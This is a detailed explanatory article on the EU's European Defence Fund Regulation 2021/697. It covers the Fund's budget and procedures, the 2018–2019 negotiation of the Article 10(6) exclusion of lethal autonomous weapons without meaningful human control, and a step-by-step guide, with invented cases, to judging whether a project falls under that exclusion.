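# The European Defence Fund Regulation (EU) 2021/697 and its exclusion of lethal autonomous weapons

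## What the European Defence Fund pays for and who decides

The European Defence Fund is a European Union (EU) programme that pays companies and research institutes from different countries to research and develop military technology together. It runs from 1 January 2021 to 31 December 2027 under *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (the Regulation). The European Commission, the EU's executive, manages the money. Article 10(6) of the Regulation prohibits spending it on lethal autonomous weapons that leave no possibility for meaningful human control over strikes against humans.

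Article 3 of the Regulation states that the Fund aims to make Europe's defence industry more competitive, efficient and innovative, chiefly through cross-border cooperation. According to the European Commission's interim evaluation, *The European Defence Fund* (2025), decades of spending cuts, rising costs and a fragmented market had left critical gaps in Europe's armed forces, and very few member states can afford to develop the most complex systems alone. At the time of the evaluation, the Fund had 162 projects under way, on equipment including helicopters, combat drones, unmanned ground vehicles and interceptors for hypersonic missiles, and the Commission expected them to produce more than 50 prototypes. The trade journalist Martin Chomsky later put the total at 224 projects in *European Commission approves €1 billion EDF work programme to boost defence R&D cooperation*.

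The Regulation calls a supported project an "action" and distinguishes two kinds. A research action aims at new knowledge, mostly through applied research, and must focus exclusively on defence. A development action turns knowledge into a product or upgrades an existing one. It can cover the design, a working prototype, tests, qualification (evidence that the design meets its requirements) and certification by a national authority. The definition of a development action excludes "the production or use of weapons", so the Fund can pay for a prototype missile and its test flights but not for the missiles that an army then orders. Member states decide whether to buy what the Fund helps develop, and the European Commission accepts that the Fund will succeed only if they do.

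### Lethal autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

A lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has switched it on or launched it. Its sensors and software determine what it strikes and when. Autonomy is a matter of degree, but a drone that searches an area for anything resembling a tank and dives on what it finds fits this description, while a missile that homes in on a ship chosen by its operators does not. The Regulation uses the term without defining it.

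People who want to restrict these weapons start from the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and to weigh expected civilian harm against military gain. Those judgments depend on context that software interprets poorly, such as when a soldier is trying to surrender or a farmer is carrying a rifle. If the software gets it wrong, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible, since no person chose the target. Cheap autonomous weapons could also make it easier to start a war or to kill on a large scale. Some critics think it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide whether a person dies, however accurate it is.

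Opponents of restriction reply that some threats, such as an incoming missile, arrive too fast for a human decision, and that jamming can cut a remotely piloted drone's radio link. They add that software does not panic or take revenge and might one day make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers. They also argue that the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and that a country that restricts these weapons alone may face an enemy that does not. Much of this dispute is about performance, which better evidence could in principle settle, but no test result would answer the moral objection.

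Many governments and campaigners have proposed meaningful human control as the standard. It requires that people have real command over a weapon's use of force. An operator who has a few seconds to approve each target on a screen, and no means of checking it, has nominal control at best. Real control requires someone who understands how the weapon behaves, knows enough about the situation, and has the time and power to stop it. People disagree about when that person must act. On a strict view, someone must approve every attack. On a looser view, a commander may limit the type of target, the area and the duration beforehand, and then let the weapon work within those limits. The Regulation does not define meaningful human control either, so a drone that passes on the looser view could fail on the strict one.

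### The budget, and why two figures circulate

Article 4 of the Regulation, as amended, gives the Fund EUR 9.453 billion for the seven years. Of this, EUR 3.151 billion is for research actions and EUR 6.302 billion is for development actions, though the Commission may shift up to 20% from one to the other. Between 4% and 8% of the total must go to disruptive technologies, which could radically change how armed forces operate. In February 2024, an amendment added EUR 1.5 billion to the previous total of EUR 7.953 billion and reserved an equal amount for the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform, an EU scheme for investment in critical technologies.

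Yet the Commission usually cites EUR 7.3 billion, and did so in its interim evaluation more than a year after that increase. The most likely reason is that Article 4 contains the amount set in law, while the lower figure is what the Commission expects to award. The first five yearly programmes committed EUR 5.4 billion and the sixth about EUR 1 billion. A seventh of similar size would bring the total to roughly EUR 7.4 billion, too little to include the extra EUR 1.5 billion added in 2024. Even before that increase, the budget was about EUR 650 million above the Commission's figure. The EU moved EUR 260 million of this to ammunition production in 2023, and similar transfers to other defence programmes probably explain the rest. EUR 7.3 billion is therefore the safer estimate of the money available.

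### From work programme to grant agreement

A work programme lists the topics the Commission will fund. Until 2026 the Commission had to draw one up every year. Except in the part for disruptive technologies, the topics must fall within three broad fields, one of which is "engagement and effectors", the military term for weapons and other means of acting on a target.

The Commission cannot adopt a work programme alone. A committee of member state representatives votes on the draft by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If the committee reaches no opinion, the Regulation bars the Commission from adopting the draft, although EU law often allows adoption in such cases. The European Defence Agency, through which member states coordinate their military planning, attends as an observer, and the European Parliament has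 no vote.

The Commission then publishes calls for proposals. It may award money without a call only in exceptional cases, for instance to continue work begun by an earlier consortium. The 2026 calls offered EUR 1.006 billion and drew a record 612 proposals, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Defence Fund sees record project proposals under 2026 funding calls* (2026). Half of the money was for major capabilities, including a battle tank, a multiple rocket launcher and a semi-autonomous naval vessel.

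Commission staff first check whether each proposal is admissible and eligible. The eligibility rules cover both the applicants (Article 9) and the project (Article 10), and the exclusion of autonomous weapons is one of the project rules. A proposal that fails an eligibility rule is rejected whatever its technical quality, whereas a weakness under one award criterion can be offset by strength under another.

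Independent experts help the Commission evaluate the remaining proposals, and an ethics screening takes place before any grant agreement. The award criteria changed in late 2026. Under the original Article 12, the experts scored every proposal on six points, including innovation, competitiveness and Europe's independence from outside suppliers. The new criteria are in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which negotiators agreed in May 2026. Every proposal is now scored on its excellence and on the quality and efficiency of the work, and the Commission adds one or more criteria from a longer list for each call. Neither version includes a criterion on human control over weapons, so if the eligibility check and the ethics review both miss such a problem, the scoring is unlikely to catch it.

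This was the third amendment of the Regulation. Europalov's *Forsvarsberedskap og tilrettelegging av forsvarsinvesteringer knyttet til farlige stoffer (Omnibus V)* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law, gives the amendment's number as Regulation (EU) 2026/2382 and its publication date as 3 November 2026, which puts its entry into force on 23 November. The amendment also allows work programmes that span several years. It removes a sentence that reserved selection and award for the Commission when another body manages part of the Fund, although the recitals (the explanatory preamble) still require any such body to follow the Regulation's procedures. Like the amendments of 2024 and 2025, the agreed text did not change Article 7 on ethics or Article 10 on eligible projects.

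After the evaluation, the Commission drafts an award decision, and the same committee of member states votes on it under the same rules. Some of the governments voting on a weapon may be its future customers, because for a prototype the consortium (the group of applicants) must submit official documents showing that at least two countries intend to buy the product or use the technology.

The last step is the grant agreement, the contract between the Commission and the consortium. It must specify the conditions for any ethically sensitive work. If the project involves classified information, the security rules must be in place before the parties sign.

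### Who may apply

Applicants must be established and have their top management in the EU or in an associated country (a non-member that takes part in the Fund). A company controlled by any other country, or by a firm based in one, is normally ineligible. It can qualify if the government of the country where it is established approves guarantees that the foreign owner will not restrict the work, see sensitive information or take control of the results.

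A consortium needs at least three organisations from three different countries. By the European Commission's count, consortia average 19 participants from eight countries. Feasibility studies and projects on disruptive technologies are exempt from the minimum, so a single start-up can apply for these. For disruptive technologies, the Commission has also halved the length of the application and cut the number of award criteria, according to The Brussels Times' *EU amends defence funding processes, sets stage for Ukraine's involvement*. The exclusion in Article 10(6) applies to all applicants, including single start-ups.

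In the Fund's first years, Norway was the only associated country taking part. Ukrainian organisations could join research projects as unpaid partners or sell goods and services to a consortium, but they could not receive grants. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025), adopted on 19 December, added Ukraine to the list of associated countries. The two sides signed an agreement on the terms in Kyiv on 13 July 2026. h.ua's *Рада ратифікувала дві угоди з ЄС у сфері оборонної промисловості* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian parliament ratified it in September with 312 votes. President Zelensky had signed the ratification law by 2 October, according to BlackSeaNews' *Зеленський підписав закон про участь України в Європейському оборонному фонді*. On 2 October the Commission called the agreement's entry into force "imminent". Ukrainian applicants could already enter the 2026 calls,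 whose results are due by March 2027, but a consortium with a Ukrainian member would need to confirm that the agreement is in force before counting on the money.

The third amendment, which applies retroactively from 1 January 2025, lets the Fund pay for tests that a consortium carries out at Ukrainian facilities. The recitals, as reproduced by Europalov, describe round-the-clock testing "under realistic operational conditions" as not readily available inside the EU.

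### What a prototype stands to lose

Article 13 of the Regulation allows the Fund to cover up to 100% of the eligible costs of most activities. The main exception is prototypes, for which the basic rate is 20%. For a prototype with eligible costs of EUR 40 million, the basic contribution is therefore EUR 8 million.

Bonuses can raise the Fund's share of the costs. A development project earns 10 percentage points if it belongs to PESCO, a framework in which EU governments commit themselves to joint military projects. It earns another 10 if at least 15% of the costs go to mid-caps, firms too big to count as small or medium-sized but with no more than 3,000 employees. Small and medium-sized firms also earn the project points if they account for at least 10% of the costs, and firms based in countries where none of the larger partners is based count double. Suppose our EUR 40 million prototype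 is a PESCO project, with EUR 6 million of the work going to mid-caps and EUR 4 million to small firms that count double. The bonuses come to 10, 10 and 20 points, 40 in all, but the Regulation caps them at 35. The Fund then pays 55%, or EUR 22 million.

So a consortium whose prototype turns out to be ineligible has to find between EUR 8 million and EUR 22 million elsewhere, on top of the EUR 18 million to EUR 32 million it already had to raise. Consortia often struggle to raise even the second sum. The European Commission reported that some projects still lacked their national co-financing several years after starting.

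The loss can be larger still, because a weapon that falls under the exclusion can get none of the funding that newer rules allow. Since the December 2025 amendment, a member state may transfer some of its regional development money to the Fund, and that money may cover the whole cost of a prototype, EUR 40 million in this example. The Fund may also now pay in full for the next stages, which are tests, qualification and certification, because the Council of the EU's agreed text removes the old ceiling of 80%.

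## How Parliament and Council negotiated the exclusion of autonomous weapons

The Commission's original proposal for the Fund, published in June 2018, contained no ban on autonomous weapons. The European Parliament asked for one that year. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, did not include one in its negotiating mandate. The two sides settled the wording on the night of 19 to 20 February 2019 in a trilogue, a closed negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission. Trilogues have no public minutes, so the successive drafts are the best evidence of what the negotiators intended each phrase to do.

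### The precursor programme and Parliament's resolution

The dispute began over a smaller scheme, the European Defence Industrial Development Programme, which had EUR 500 million for joint weapons development in 2019 and 2020. Parliament's March 2018 position on the programme ruled out support for weapons of mass destruction, anti-personnel landmines, incendiary weapons and fully autonomous weapons. A European Parliament summary describes the last category as weapons that can strike with "the minimum of human control", while PubAffairs Bruxelles' *MEPs approve first EU programme dedicated to the defence industry* describes them as able to strike without meaningful human control.

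On either version, Parliament failed to get its ban. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1092 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), which set up the programme, excludes only products that international law prohibits. Autonomous weapons appear only in a recital, which can guide the interpretation of a law but cannot prohibit anything. The recital made the eligibility of weapons designed for lethal strikes "without any human control over the engagement decisions" depend on developments in international law. No treaty banned such weapons, so they remained eligible.

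Another recital stated that member states were developing unmanned aircraft, vehicles and vessels, that their use included strikes on military targets, and that nothing in the law should hinder their legitimate use. It came from Parliament's report, according to a negotiating paper of the Council of the EU. Parliament therefore did not oppose armed drones as such in early 2018, although by December it wanted to suspend funding for them.

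On 12 September 2018 Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. Six political groups had tabled it, from the centre-right EPP to the left-wing GUE/NGL. Most of it concerned diplomacy, as Parliament wanted the EU to agree a common position before a United Nations meeting that November. But in the *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the European Parliament also recalled the March position on the precursor programme and said it was willing to adopt a similar one for the Fund. The Greens/EFA group, which started the initiative, had named this as an aim the day before in *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* (2018).

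The resolution defined lethal autonomous weapons as those without meaningful human control over "the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets". Three months later, Parliament put the same words into its amendment to the Fund's Regulation.

### How the wording changed from June 2018 to February 2019

The Council of the EU's working papers *Presidency Compromise Proposals in follow-up to the second trilogue* (2019) and *Outcome of the third trilogue* (2019) show the drafts in parallel columns. The provision is Article 11(6) in these drafts and became Article 10(6) in the final Regulation.

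| Draft | Effect on autonomous weapons | Human control | Decisions covered | Strikes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, June 2018 | Recital only: eligible unless international law changes | "any human control" | Engagement | Lethal strikes |
| Council mandates, November 2018 and early 2019 | Same recital, no ban | As in the Commission's text | As in the Commission's text | As in the Commission's text |
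| Parliament, December 2018 | Ban in the article, drones named | "meaningful human control" | Selecting and attacking individual targets | All |
| Council Presidency, 6 February 2019 | Ban in the article, exception for defensive systems in the recital | "possibility for human control" | Engagement | Lethal strikes |
| Trilogue, 19 to 20 February 2019 | Ban in the article, exception for defensive systems in both places | "possibility for meaningful human control" | Selection and engagement | Strikes against humans |

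The Commission's text was almost a copy of the precursor's. It would have let the Fund pay for weapons that kill without any human involvement, as long as no treaty banned them.

Parliament's amendment turned this into a binding ban. However, it added autonomous weapons to the existing rule on internationally prohibited products with the words "In particular", so a consortium could have argued that the ban covered only weapons that were already illegal. Parliament also left the Commission's recital unchanged, so its version still made the eligibility of these weapons depend on future international law, even though the amendment banned them.

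Member state ambassadors agreed the Council's first position on 14 November 2018, according to the Council of the EU. That position kept the Commission's recital with only editorial changes, as did a revised mandate in early 2019.

The negotiators met for nine hours on 5 February 2019 without reaching agreement. Agence Europe's *No European Parliament/Council Interinstitutional Agreement on European Defence Fund 2021-2027* (2019) lists ethical control and the eligibility of projects among the main political points. The next day Romania, which held the Council's rotating presidency, sent the other governments a compromise to discuss. It was a proposal for a new mandate, so it shows only what the Presidency thought governments might accept.

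The Romanian Presidency conceded the principle of a ban and put autonomous weapons in a separate sentence. This removed the first weakness in Parliament's draft, because a weapon could now be ineligible even if no treaty prohibited it. In return, the Presidency took most of the terms from the Commission's recital. Control no longer had to be "meaningful", and it had to cover only the decision to attack, not the choice of target. Software could therefore have picked every target, provided that an operator had at least nominal control over the attack.

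The Presidency also added the words "the possibility for". Parliament had wanted to exclude weapons without meaningful human control, but the new wording excludes only weapons without the possibility of such control. Manufacturers can meet this requirement more easily, because a design may allow control that its users do not always exercise. Parliament never got the words removed.

Two other changes of 6 February also remained. The first removed the explicit mention of unmanned aerial vehicles, though a drone can still be a lethal autonomous weapon. The second replaced Parliament's wording that the programme "shall not fund" these weapons with a compromise that referred to "actions for the development of" them. This matches the wording of the general rule on prohibited products, but it raises the question of whether the ban covers early research.

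At the trilogue of 19 to 20 February, Parliament got the words "meaningful" and "selection" back into the exclusion. A person's nominal approval of a target that software had chosen would no longer be enough to make a weapon eligible for funding. Agence Europe's *Partial European Parliament/Council political agreement on future European Defence Fund* cites an unnamed source who said that much of the discussion on ineligible projects concerned "killer robots", the campaigners' name for these weapons.

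Parliament accepted a narrower range of strikes than it had proposed. Its draft had covered attacks on any individual target, including an empty vehicle or a radar, but the agreed text covers only "strikes against humans". This is wider than the Presidency's "lethal strikes" in that it can include an attack that injures people without killing them. It is probably also narrower, because a strike on a tank usually kills the crew but may not count as a strike against humans. The limit may have suited both sides, since the moral objection to autonomous weapons is strongest where the target is a person, and governments had reason to keep funding systems that attack missiles, ships and vehicles.

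Governments also obtained a stronger exception for early warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes". The Presidency had proposed it only for the recital, but the trilogue text also includes it in the article, which makes it binding.

The clean text that the Council of the EU circulated on 1 March 2019 no longer contains the Commission's example of weapons built for lethal strikes without human control, which removes the contradiction in the preamble. Parliament's April version, which marks each deletion with a symbol, confirms the cut. The preamble keeps a general statement that the eligibility of new weapons also depends on developments in international law. A future treaty could therefore make more projects ineligible, but a weapon that falls under the exclusion is ineligible even without a treaty.

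The available sources do not name any government that resisted the ban. The closest account is in *The European Defence Fund: autonomous weapons and the EU budget* (2024), where Anna Turek writes that some member states had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks, but does not identify them. Turek is a lawyer at the European Parliament who wrote the paper in a personal capacity for Article 36, a non-profit that works to reduce harm from weapons.

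### The bans Parliament did not get

Autonomous weapons were one item on a longer list. In the same amendment Parliament asked the EU not to fund:

- incendiary weapons, including white phosphorus, a chemical that ignites in air and causes severe burns
- ammunition made with depleted uranium, a dense metal that pierces armour
- small arms developed mainly for export, where no member state had asked for them
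- any work that contributes to weapons of mass destruction or to related warhead and missile technology
- products capable of committing or facilitating serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime

Neither the compromise of 6 February nor the trilogue text contained any of these. The last item would have been very hard to apply, because almost any weapon can facilitate a war crime. Read literally, it could have stopped most of the Fund's work on weapons. The bans on specific munitions had no such problem, so the negotiators left them out more for political reasons than because they were hard to draft.

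Parliament also proposed a recital that asked the Council to try to decide on the use of armed drones before 31 December 2020 and barred funding for their development until that decision took effect. The Council did not accept this either, and the Fund's projects now include combat drones.

These rejected demands can still mislead applicants. The European Parliament's *Proposal for a Regulation establishing the European Defence Fund*, an online history of the law, lists serious violations of humanitarian and human rights law, terrorism and organised crime as "not eligible for funding". The adopted Article 10(6) contains only the exclusion of autonomous weapons and the general rule on products that international law prohibits.

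The general rule still covers part of what Parliament's dropped clauses would have excluded. Every member state has joined the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, so projects to develop them are ineligible anyway. Nuclear weapons are less clear, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises France as a nuclear-weapon state but forbids most other countries to build such weapons. No general treaty bans white phosphorus or depleted uranium, so the loss of Parliament's clauses makes a difference for these.

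### The votes and the reactions

Parliament was much more divided over the Fund than over autonomous weapons. Agence Europe's *European Defence Fund, European Parliament ready for negotiations with Council* reports that Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 12 December 2018 by 337 votes to 178, with 109 abstentions. That is 54% in favour, compared with 83% for the September resolution. Members were voting on the whole position, including the principle of EU money for weapons and the rules on ethics, so the figures do not measure support for the ban itself.

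The February deal then split Parliament over who would control the Fund. Parliament had wanted the work programmes adopted as delegated acts, which it can block, but it accepted implementing acts, on which it has no vote. According to Agence Europe, the EPP and the liberal ALDE group backed the approach of Parliament's lead negotiator, Zdzisław Krasnodębski of the conservative ECR group, while the centre-left S&D and the Greens opposed it. The concession matters for the exclusion because Parliament's influence over individual projects now depends heavily on the wording it secured in 2019.

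The Greens made the same complaint while claiming the ban on autonomous weapons as their own achievement. In Greens/EFA's *Deal on EU fund a worrying gift to defence industry*, their defence spokesperson, Reinhard Bütikofer, called the result "a scandal" and said that a right-wing majority had sacrificed positions that Parliament's industry committee had supported. He also said that the deal allowed the Fund to finance "new nukes and other weapons of mass destruction". That goes too far for chemical and biological weapons, which the general rule still excluded, although negotiators had dropped the explicit ban on weapons of mass destruction.

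PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that had campaigned for an international ban on autonomous weapons since 2013, also had a mixed reaction. Its representative Daan Kayser called the decision "an important step" and urged national governments to stop funding such weapons too, but warned that the Fund could still pay for other controversial weapons without parliamentary scrutiny.

The European Parliament's history of the law presents the case for the Fund as strategic autonomy, meaning Europe's ability to act without depending on others, through EU money that adds to national investment. For supporters with this priority, the deal preserved what mattered most, because it kept support for research, prototypes and testing and excluded only a narrow class of weapons. The resolution of September 2018 had stressed that EU forces operated no lethal autonomous weapons at the time, so the exclusion affected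 none of their existing systems.

Parliament approved the agreed text on 18 April 2019. The Greens had tabled sixteen further amendments and GUE/NGL one, but according to the Council of the EU, the plenary adopted only the industry committee's amendment, which contained the trilogue deal. The budget and the terms for associated countries were still unsettled, which delayed the law for almost two years while governments negotiated the EU's overall spending for 2021 to 2027. They cut the Fund from the EUR 13 billion that the Commission had proposed to EUR 7.953 billion.

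The Council adopted its position on 16 March 2021, with all 27 governments in favour. Parliament gave its final approval on 29 April, and the Regulation entered into force on 12 May. Turek argues that the unanimous vote deserves weight in international talks, because governments that had questioned meaningful human control as a standard had written it into binding law. The vote shows that they would accept the phrase as a condition for EU funding. It is weaker evidence that they endorsed it as a general rule for weapons, since each government was voting on a programme worth billions of euros and could not reject one clause alone.

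### The wording since 2019

The exclusion barely changed during the two years of budget talks. The adopted article begins with "Moreover" where the 2019 text had "also", and it has a few other editorial changes. Recital 10, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*, repeats the substance of the article.

Parliament has continued to seek broader restrictions than it obtained in the Regulation. Turek notes that in February 2022 Parliament called for negotiations on a treaty prohibiting fully autonomous weapons. The exclusion restricts only what the Fund may pay for, so member states remain free to develop the same weapons with their own money. Turek suggests inviting the officials who run the Fund to explain in international talks how they apply meaningful human control.

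The exclusion does not automatically apply to other EU programmes. Since 2023 the EU has adopted separate laws to support ammunition production (Regulation 2023/1525), joint procurement (Regulation 2023/2418) and the defence industry more broadly (Regulation 2025/2643). Each law has its own eligibility rules, and these, rather than Article 10(6), are the starting point for judging a project under it. Similarly, a successor to the Fund from 2028 will be subject to the exclusion only if its own legislation includes it.

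## How to judge whether a project falls under the exclusion

Article 10(6) of the Regulation contains two tests. A project fails the first if applicable international law prohibits the use, development or production of what it would develop. It fails the second, the exclusion of autonomous weapons, only if it meets every element of one long sentence. An assessor can take the elements in this order:

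1. Does applicable international law already prohibit the weapon? If so, the project is ineligible.
2. If not, is the project an action for the weapon's development?
3. Is the weapon a lethal autonomous weapon?
4. Does it lack even the possibility for meaningful human control?
5. Does it lack that control over selection decisions, engagement decisions or both?
6. Does it lack that control when it strikes humans?
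7. Is the project for an early warning system or a defensive countermeasure?

If international law does not prohibit the weapon, the project is ineligible only if the answers to questions 2 to 6 are all yes and the answer to question 7 is no.

Article 2 does not define "lethal autonomous weapon", "meaningful human control", "strikes against humans" or "countermeasures". Recital 10 does not define them either, but it gives a purpose for the exclusion, which is to respect the international obligations of the EU and its member states. The Commission therefore has to interpret these terms when it checks eligibility, and a rejected applicant can challenge its interpretation in the EU courts.

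### Does international law already prohibit the weapon?

No treaty prohibits autonomous weapons as a class. States have discussed such a treaty for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted a report, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) discusses. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) described the result as agreement among 128 states on the basic elements of a definition. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye was willing to accept those elements on the understanding that they did not "create new legal obligations".

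UN talks on AI weapons ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), written for the advocacy group Lex International. Even if countries meet the 2028 deadline, the result will probably come too late for the Fund, which ends on 31 December 2027.

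A particular autonomous weapon can still be unlawful under the existing law of armed conflict, which prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. A munition whose sensors cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians may fail this test.

The word "applicable" is ambiguous where member states have different obligations. Most belong to the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, but Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have left it. A consortium from only those five countries could argue that the ban does not apply to its project. The argument is probably weak, since recital 10 refers to the obligations of the EU and its member states together, but the article does not settle the question.

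### Does the exclusion go further than existing law?

Turek infers from the two tests that lawmakers found existing international law insufficient. If it already covered these weapons, the first test would exclude them and lawmakers would not have needed the second.

The European Parliament's online history of the law instead gives lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control as an example of what international law prohibits. If that reading were right, the exclusion would only illustrate the general rule against funding what international law prohibits, and a consortium could defend its weapon by showing that no treaty bans it.

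The adopted text fits Turek's account better. The negotiators gave the exclusion its own subparagraph, whereas Parliament's 2018 amendment had attached it to the general rule. Parliament's history seems to follow the older draft, since it also lists bans that the negotiators dropped. But Turek's inference is a little too strong, because lawmakers also write a separate rule when they think existing law is disputed and don't want officials to have to settle the dispute. The separate rule does establish that funding does not depend on how that dispute is resolved.

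Turek also calls the Regulation "two-tier" because it excludes some weapons and requires all other projects to comply with the law and ethical principles. A project that is not excluded can therefore still fail the ethics review.

### Is the project an action for the weapon's development?

The exclusion applies to "actions for the development of" lethal autonomous weapons. A narrow reading covers only development actions, so the Fund could pay for research on a weapon whose development it could not later fund. A broad reading covers any project that aims to create such a weapon.

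The broad reading, under which the exclusion covers research as well as development, is stronger. "Development action" is a defined term, and Article 10(6) does not use it. Article 10 is also in the part of the Regulation that governs both research and development. The rule on internationally prohibited products has the same wording, so the narrow reading would also let research on chemical weapons pass the eligibility check.

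The exclusion also applies to upgrades, because Article 10 covers existing products as well as new ones. A project to add software that lets an old missile pick its own targets needs the same scrutiny as a project to develop a new missile. Under Article 19, the rules on eligible projects also apply to prizes and to feasibility studies that the Commission buys.

Components are harder to judge. The general rule covers prohibited "products and technologies", and the list of eligible activities refers several times to a "tangible or intangible component", but the exclusion mentions only weapons, so read literally it does not cover a sensor or a piece of software. Yet if assessors ignored what a component was for, a consortium could get an ineligible weapon funded by applying for its parts separately.

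### Is it a lethal autonomous weapon?

The closest thing to an official definition comes from the UN talks. The expert group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon can still meet this definition if an operator set the target's parameters in advance, or if its users can employ it without killing anyone. The September 2026 report has since superseded the draft, and neither text binds the Commission. If the Commission took a similar view, almost any weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself would count as a lethal autonomous weapon, and whether a project was excluded would depend on human control and on who or what the weapon strikes.

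The exclusion covers lethal autonomous weapons *without* the possibility of human control, which implies that some lethal autonomous weapons have it. This is hard to reconcile with the strict view that a person must approve every attack, since a weapon that always waits for approval is hardly autonomous. It fits the looser view that limits set in advance can be enough. The wording does not rule out the strict view, however, because a weapon with one mode that waits for approval and another that does not could be autonomous and still allow the control that view requires.

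### Is meaningful human control possible?

"Possibility" could refer to the weapon's design or to its conditions of use. On the first reading, a weapon avoids the exclusion if it has the equipment for meaningful human control, whether or not its users exercise it. On the second, that control must also be available where the weapon will be used. A radio link that works on a test range but fails near enemy jammers would satisfy only the first reading.

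The history of the wording favours the design reading, because the negotiators added "the possibility for" to a draft that had required control itself. But they also restored the word "meaningful", and control that nobody could exercise in any realistic battle is not meaningful. An assessor can account for both changes by examining whether people could exercise control in the conditions for which the consortium is designing the weapon.

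### Over which decisions?

The phrase "selection and engagement decisions" is best read as requiring human control over both. Under this reading, a weapon is excluded if an operator picks the target but software decides whether and when to fire. One could argue that the exclusion covers only weapons that lack control over both decisions, which would make this weapon eligible. But Parliament insisted on adding selection in order to widen the ban, and under that reading the addition would have narrowed it.

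A person can control target selection even if software finds and proposes the target, provided that the person can examine the proposal and reject it.

### Does the weapon strike humans?

A strike "against humans" could mean one aimed at people, or any strike that will foreseeably hit them. Turek describes the underlying concern as weapons whose sensors look for "target profiles representing people", which fits the first, narrower meaning. The International Committee of the Red Cross makes a similar distinction. In August 2026 it recommended a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target humans directly and separately limit what other autonomous weapons may attack.

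Because of the word "when" in the exclusion, a weapon with several uses is judged by whether humans control its strikes against people. A gun that fires at drones without supervision is eligible if it needs an operator's approval to fire at people.

### Is it a defensive system?

The exclusion is "without prejudice to" funding for early warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes". Early warning systems detect attacks and do not strike anyone. The term "countermeasures" is harder to interpret. In military usage it often means devices that defeat an incoming weapon, such as decoys, jammers and interceptors. If it has that meaning here, the clause mostly confirms that systems that do not target people remain eligible.

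A wider reading of the clause could also cover an automatic gun that defends a base by shooting intruders. Almost every army describes its weapons as defensive, so that could leave the exclusion with little or no effect. EU courts usually interpret exceptions narrowly, which is another reason to doubt this reading. Turek leaves the clause for later analysis. The clause qualifies only the exclusion, so a defensive system that international law prohibits is still ineligible.

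### Six invented cases

The cases below are illustrations, not real proposals. Each assumes that international law does not already prohibit the weapon.

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area, then dives on a target and explodes. One that searches for soldiers and cannot be contacted after launch is ineligible. The consortium could argue, using the looser view of control, that the commander chose the area and the time. But somebody makes those choices for almost any weapon, so if they were enough, the exclusion would cover almost nothing. Also, nobody could call off the attack if the soldiers surrendered.

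Suppose the same munition has a link that the user can switch off. With the link on, an operator sees each target and approves the attack. On the design reading, the munition is eligible because control is possible, even though the user can give it up. On the other reading, it is ineligible because with the link off it is the same weapon as the one above. The text slightly favours eligibility if the munition normally operates with the link on. Much depends on what the munition does when it loses contact. If it aborts, a person still controls every strike. If it continues and attacks, an enemy can remove human control by jamming the link, and a consortium that expects the munition to be used under jamming will have trouble arguing that such control is possible.

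A drone might be designed to recognise and attack only vehicles, such as tanks and trucks, without human approval. If "strikes against humans" means strikes aimed at people, the drone is eligible, even though it will usually kill any crew. If the phrase includes people whom the strike will foreseeably hit, the drone is ineligible. The first reading is more likely, because Parliament proposed covering all targets but accepted a narrower text. However, it gives an odd result for a truck full of infantry, where the soldiers are the reason for the attack. A consortium that wants certainty would have to add an operator.

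**A ship's gun against missiles.** A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and appears on radar 9 kilometres away arrives in 30 seconds, so the gun may have to fire without approval. The gun is eligible both because it does not strike humans and because it is a defensive countermeasure. If it can also fire at small boats without approval, it raises the same problem as the drone that attacks vehicles. The consortium should describe that mode separately.

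A project might develop target-recognition software that finds people in drone video and that other companies could build into a weapon. On a literal reading of the exclusion, the software is eligible because it is not a weapon, but on a purposive reading its eligibility depends on its intended use. Software that marks people on a screen for an analyst is eligible. If the consortium is designing the software to steer the munition in the first case, that work is part of developing the munition, even if another company builds the airframe. The Regulation's text does not settle whether the Fund may pay for a general tool with no stated use.

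Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones. Each drone proposes one human target a minute, which the operator must approve or reject. That leaves three seconds for each decision, with no pause. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, the operator can check only two proposals a minute, and the other 18 go unchecked.

The system's design determines what happens to the 18 proposed strikes a minute that the operator does not examine. If a drone attacks only after approval, the operator can let those proposals lapse and real control remains possible, though the operator will be under pressure to approve without looking. If a drone attacks unless the operator objects, up to 18 unexamined strikes can follow every minute, so a project with that design should be ineligible.

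The two readings of "possibility" give different results for the version that waits for approval. On the design reading, it is eligible because an army could assign fewer drones to each operator. On the reading that considers conditions of use, it is ineligible because the consortium proposes 20 drones per operator, which leaves three seconds per decision and only nominal control. The consortium could remove the doubt by using ten operators or by limiting each drone to one proposal every ten minutes. Either change would allow 30 seconds per decision.

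### What the Fund has supported

The Fund pays for a lot of work that comes close to falling under the exclusion. Defense News (2026) describes drones and autonomy as priorities in the results of the 2025 calls. The short public descriptions of such projects seldom contain enough detail to answer the questions above.

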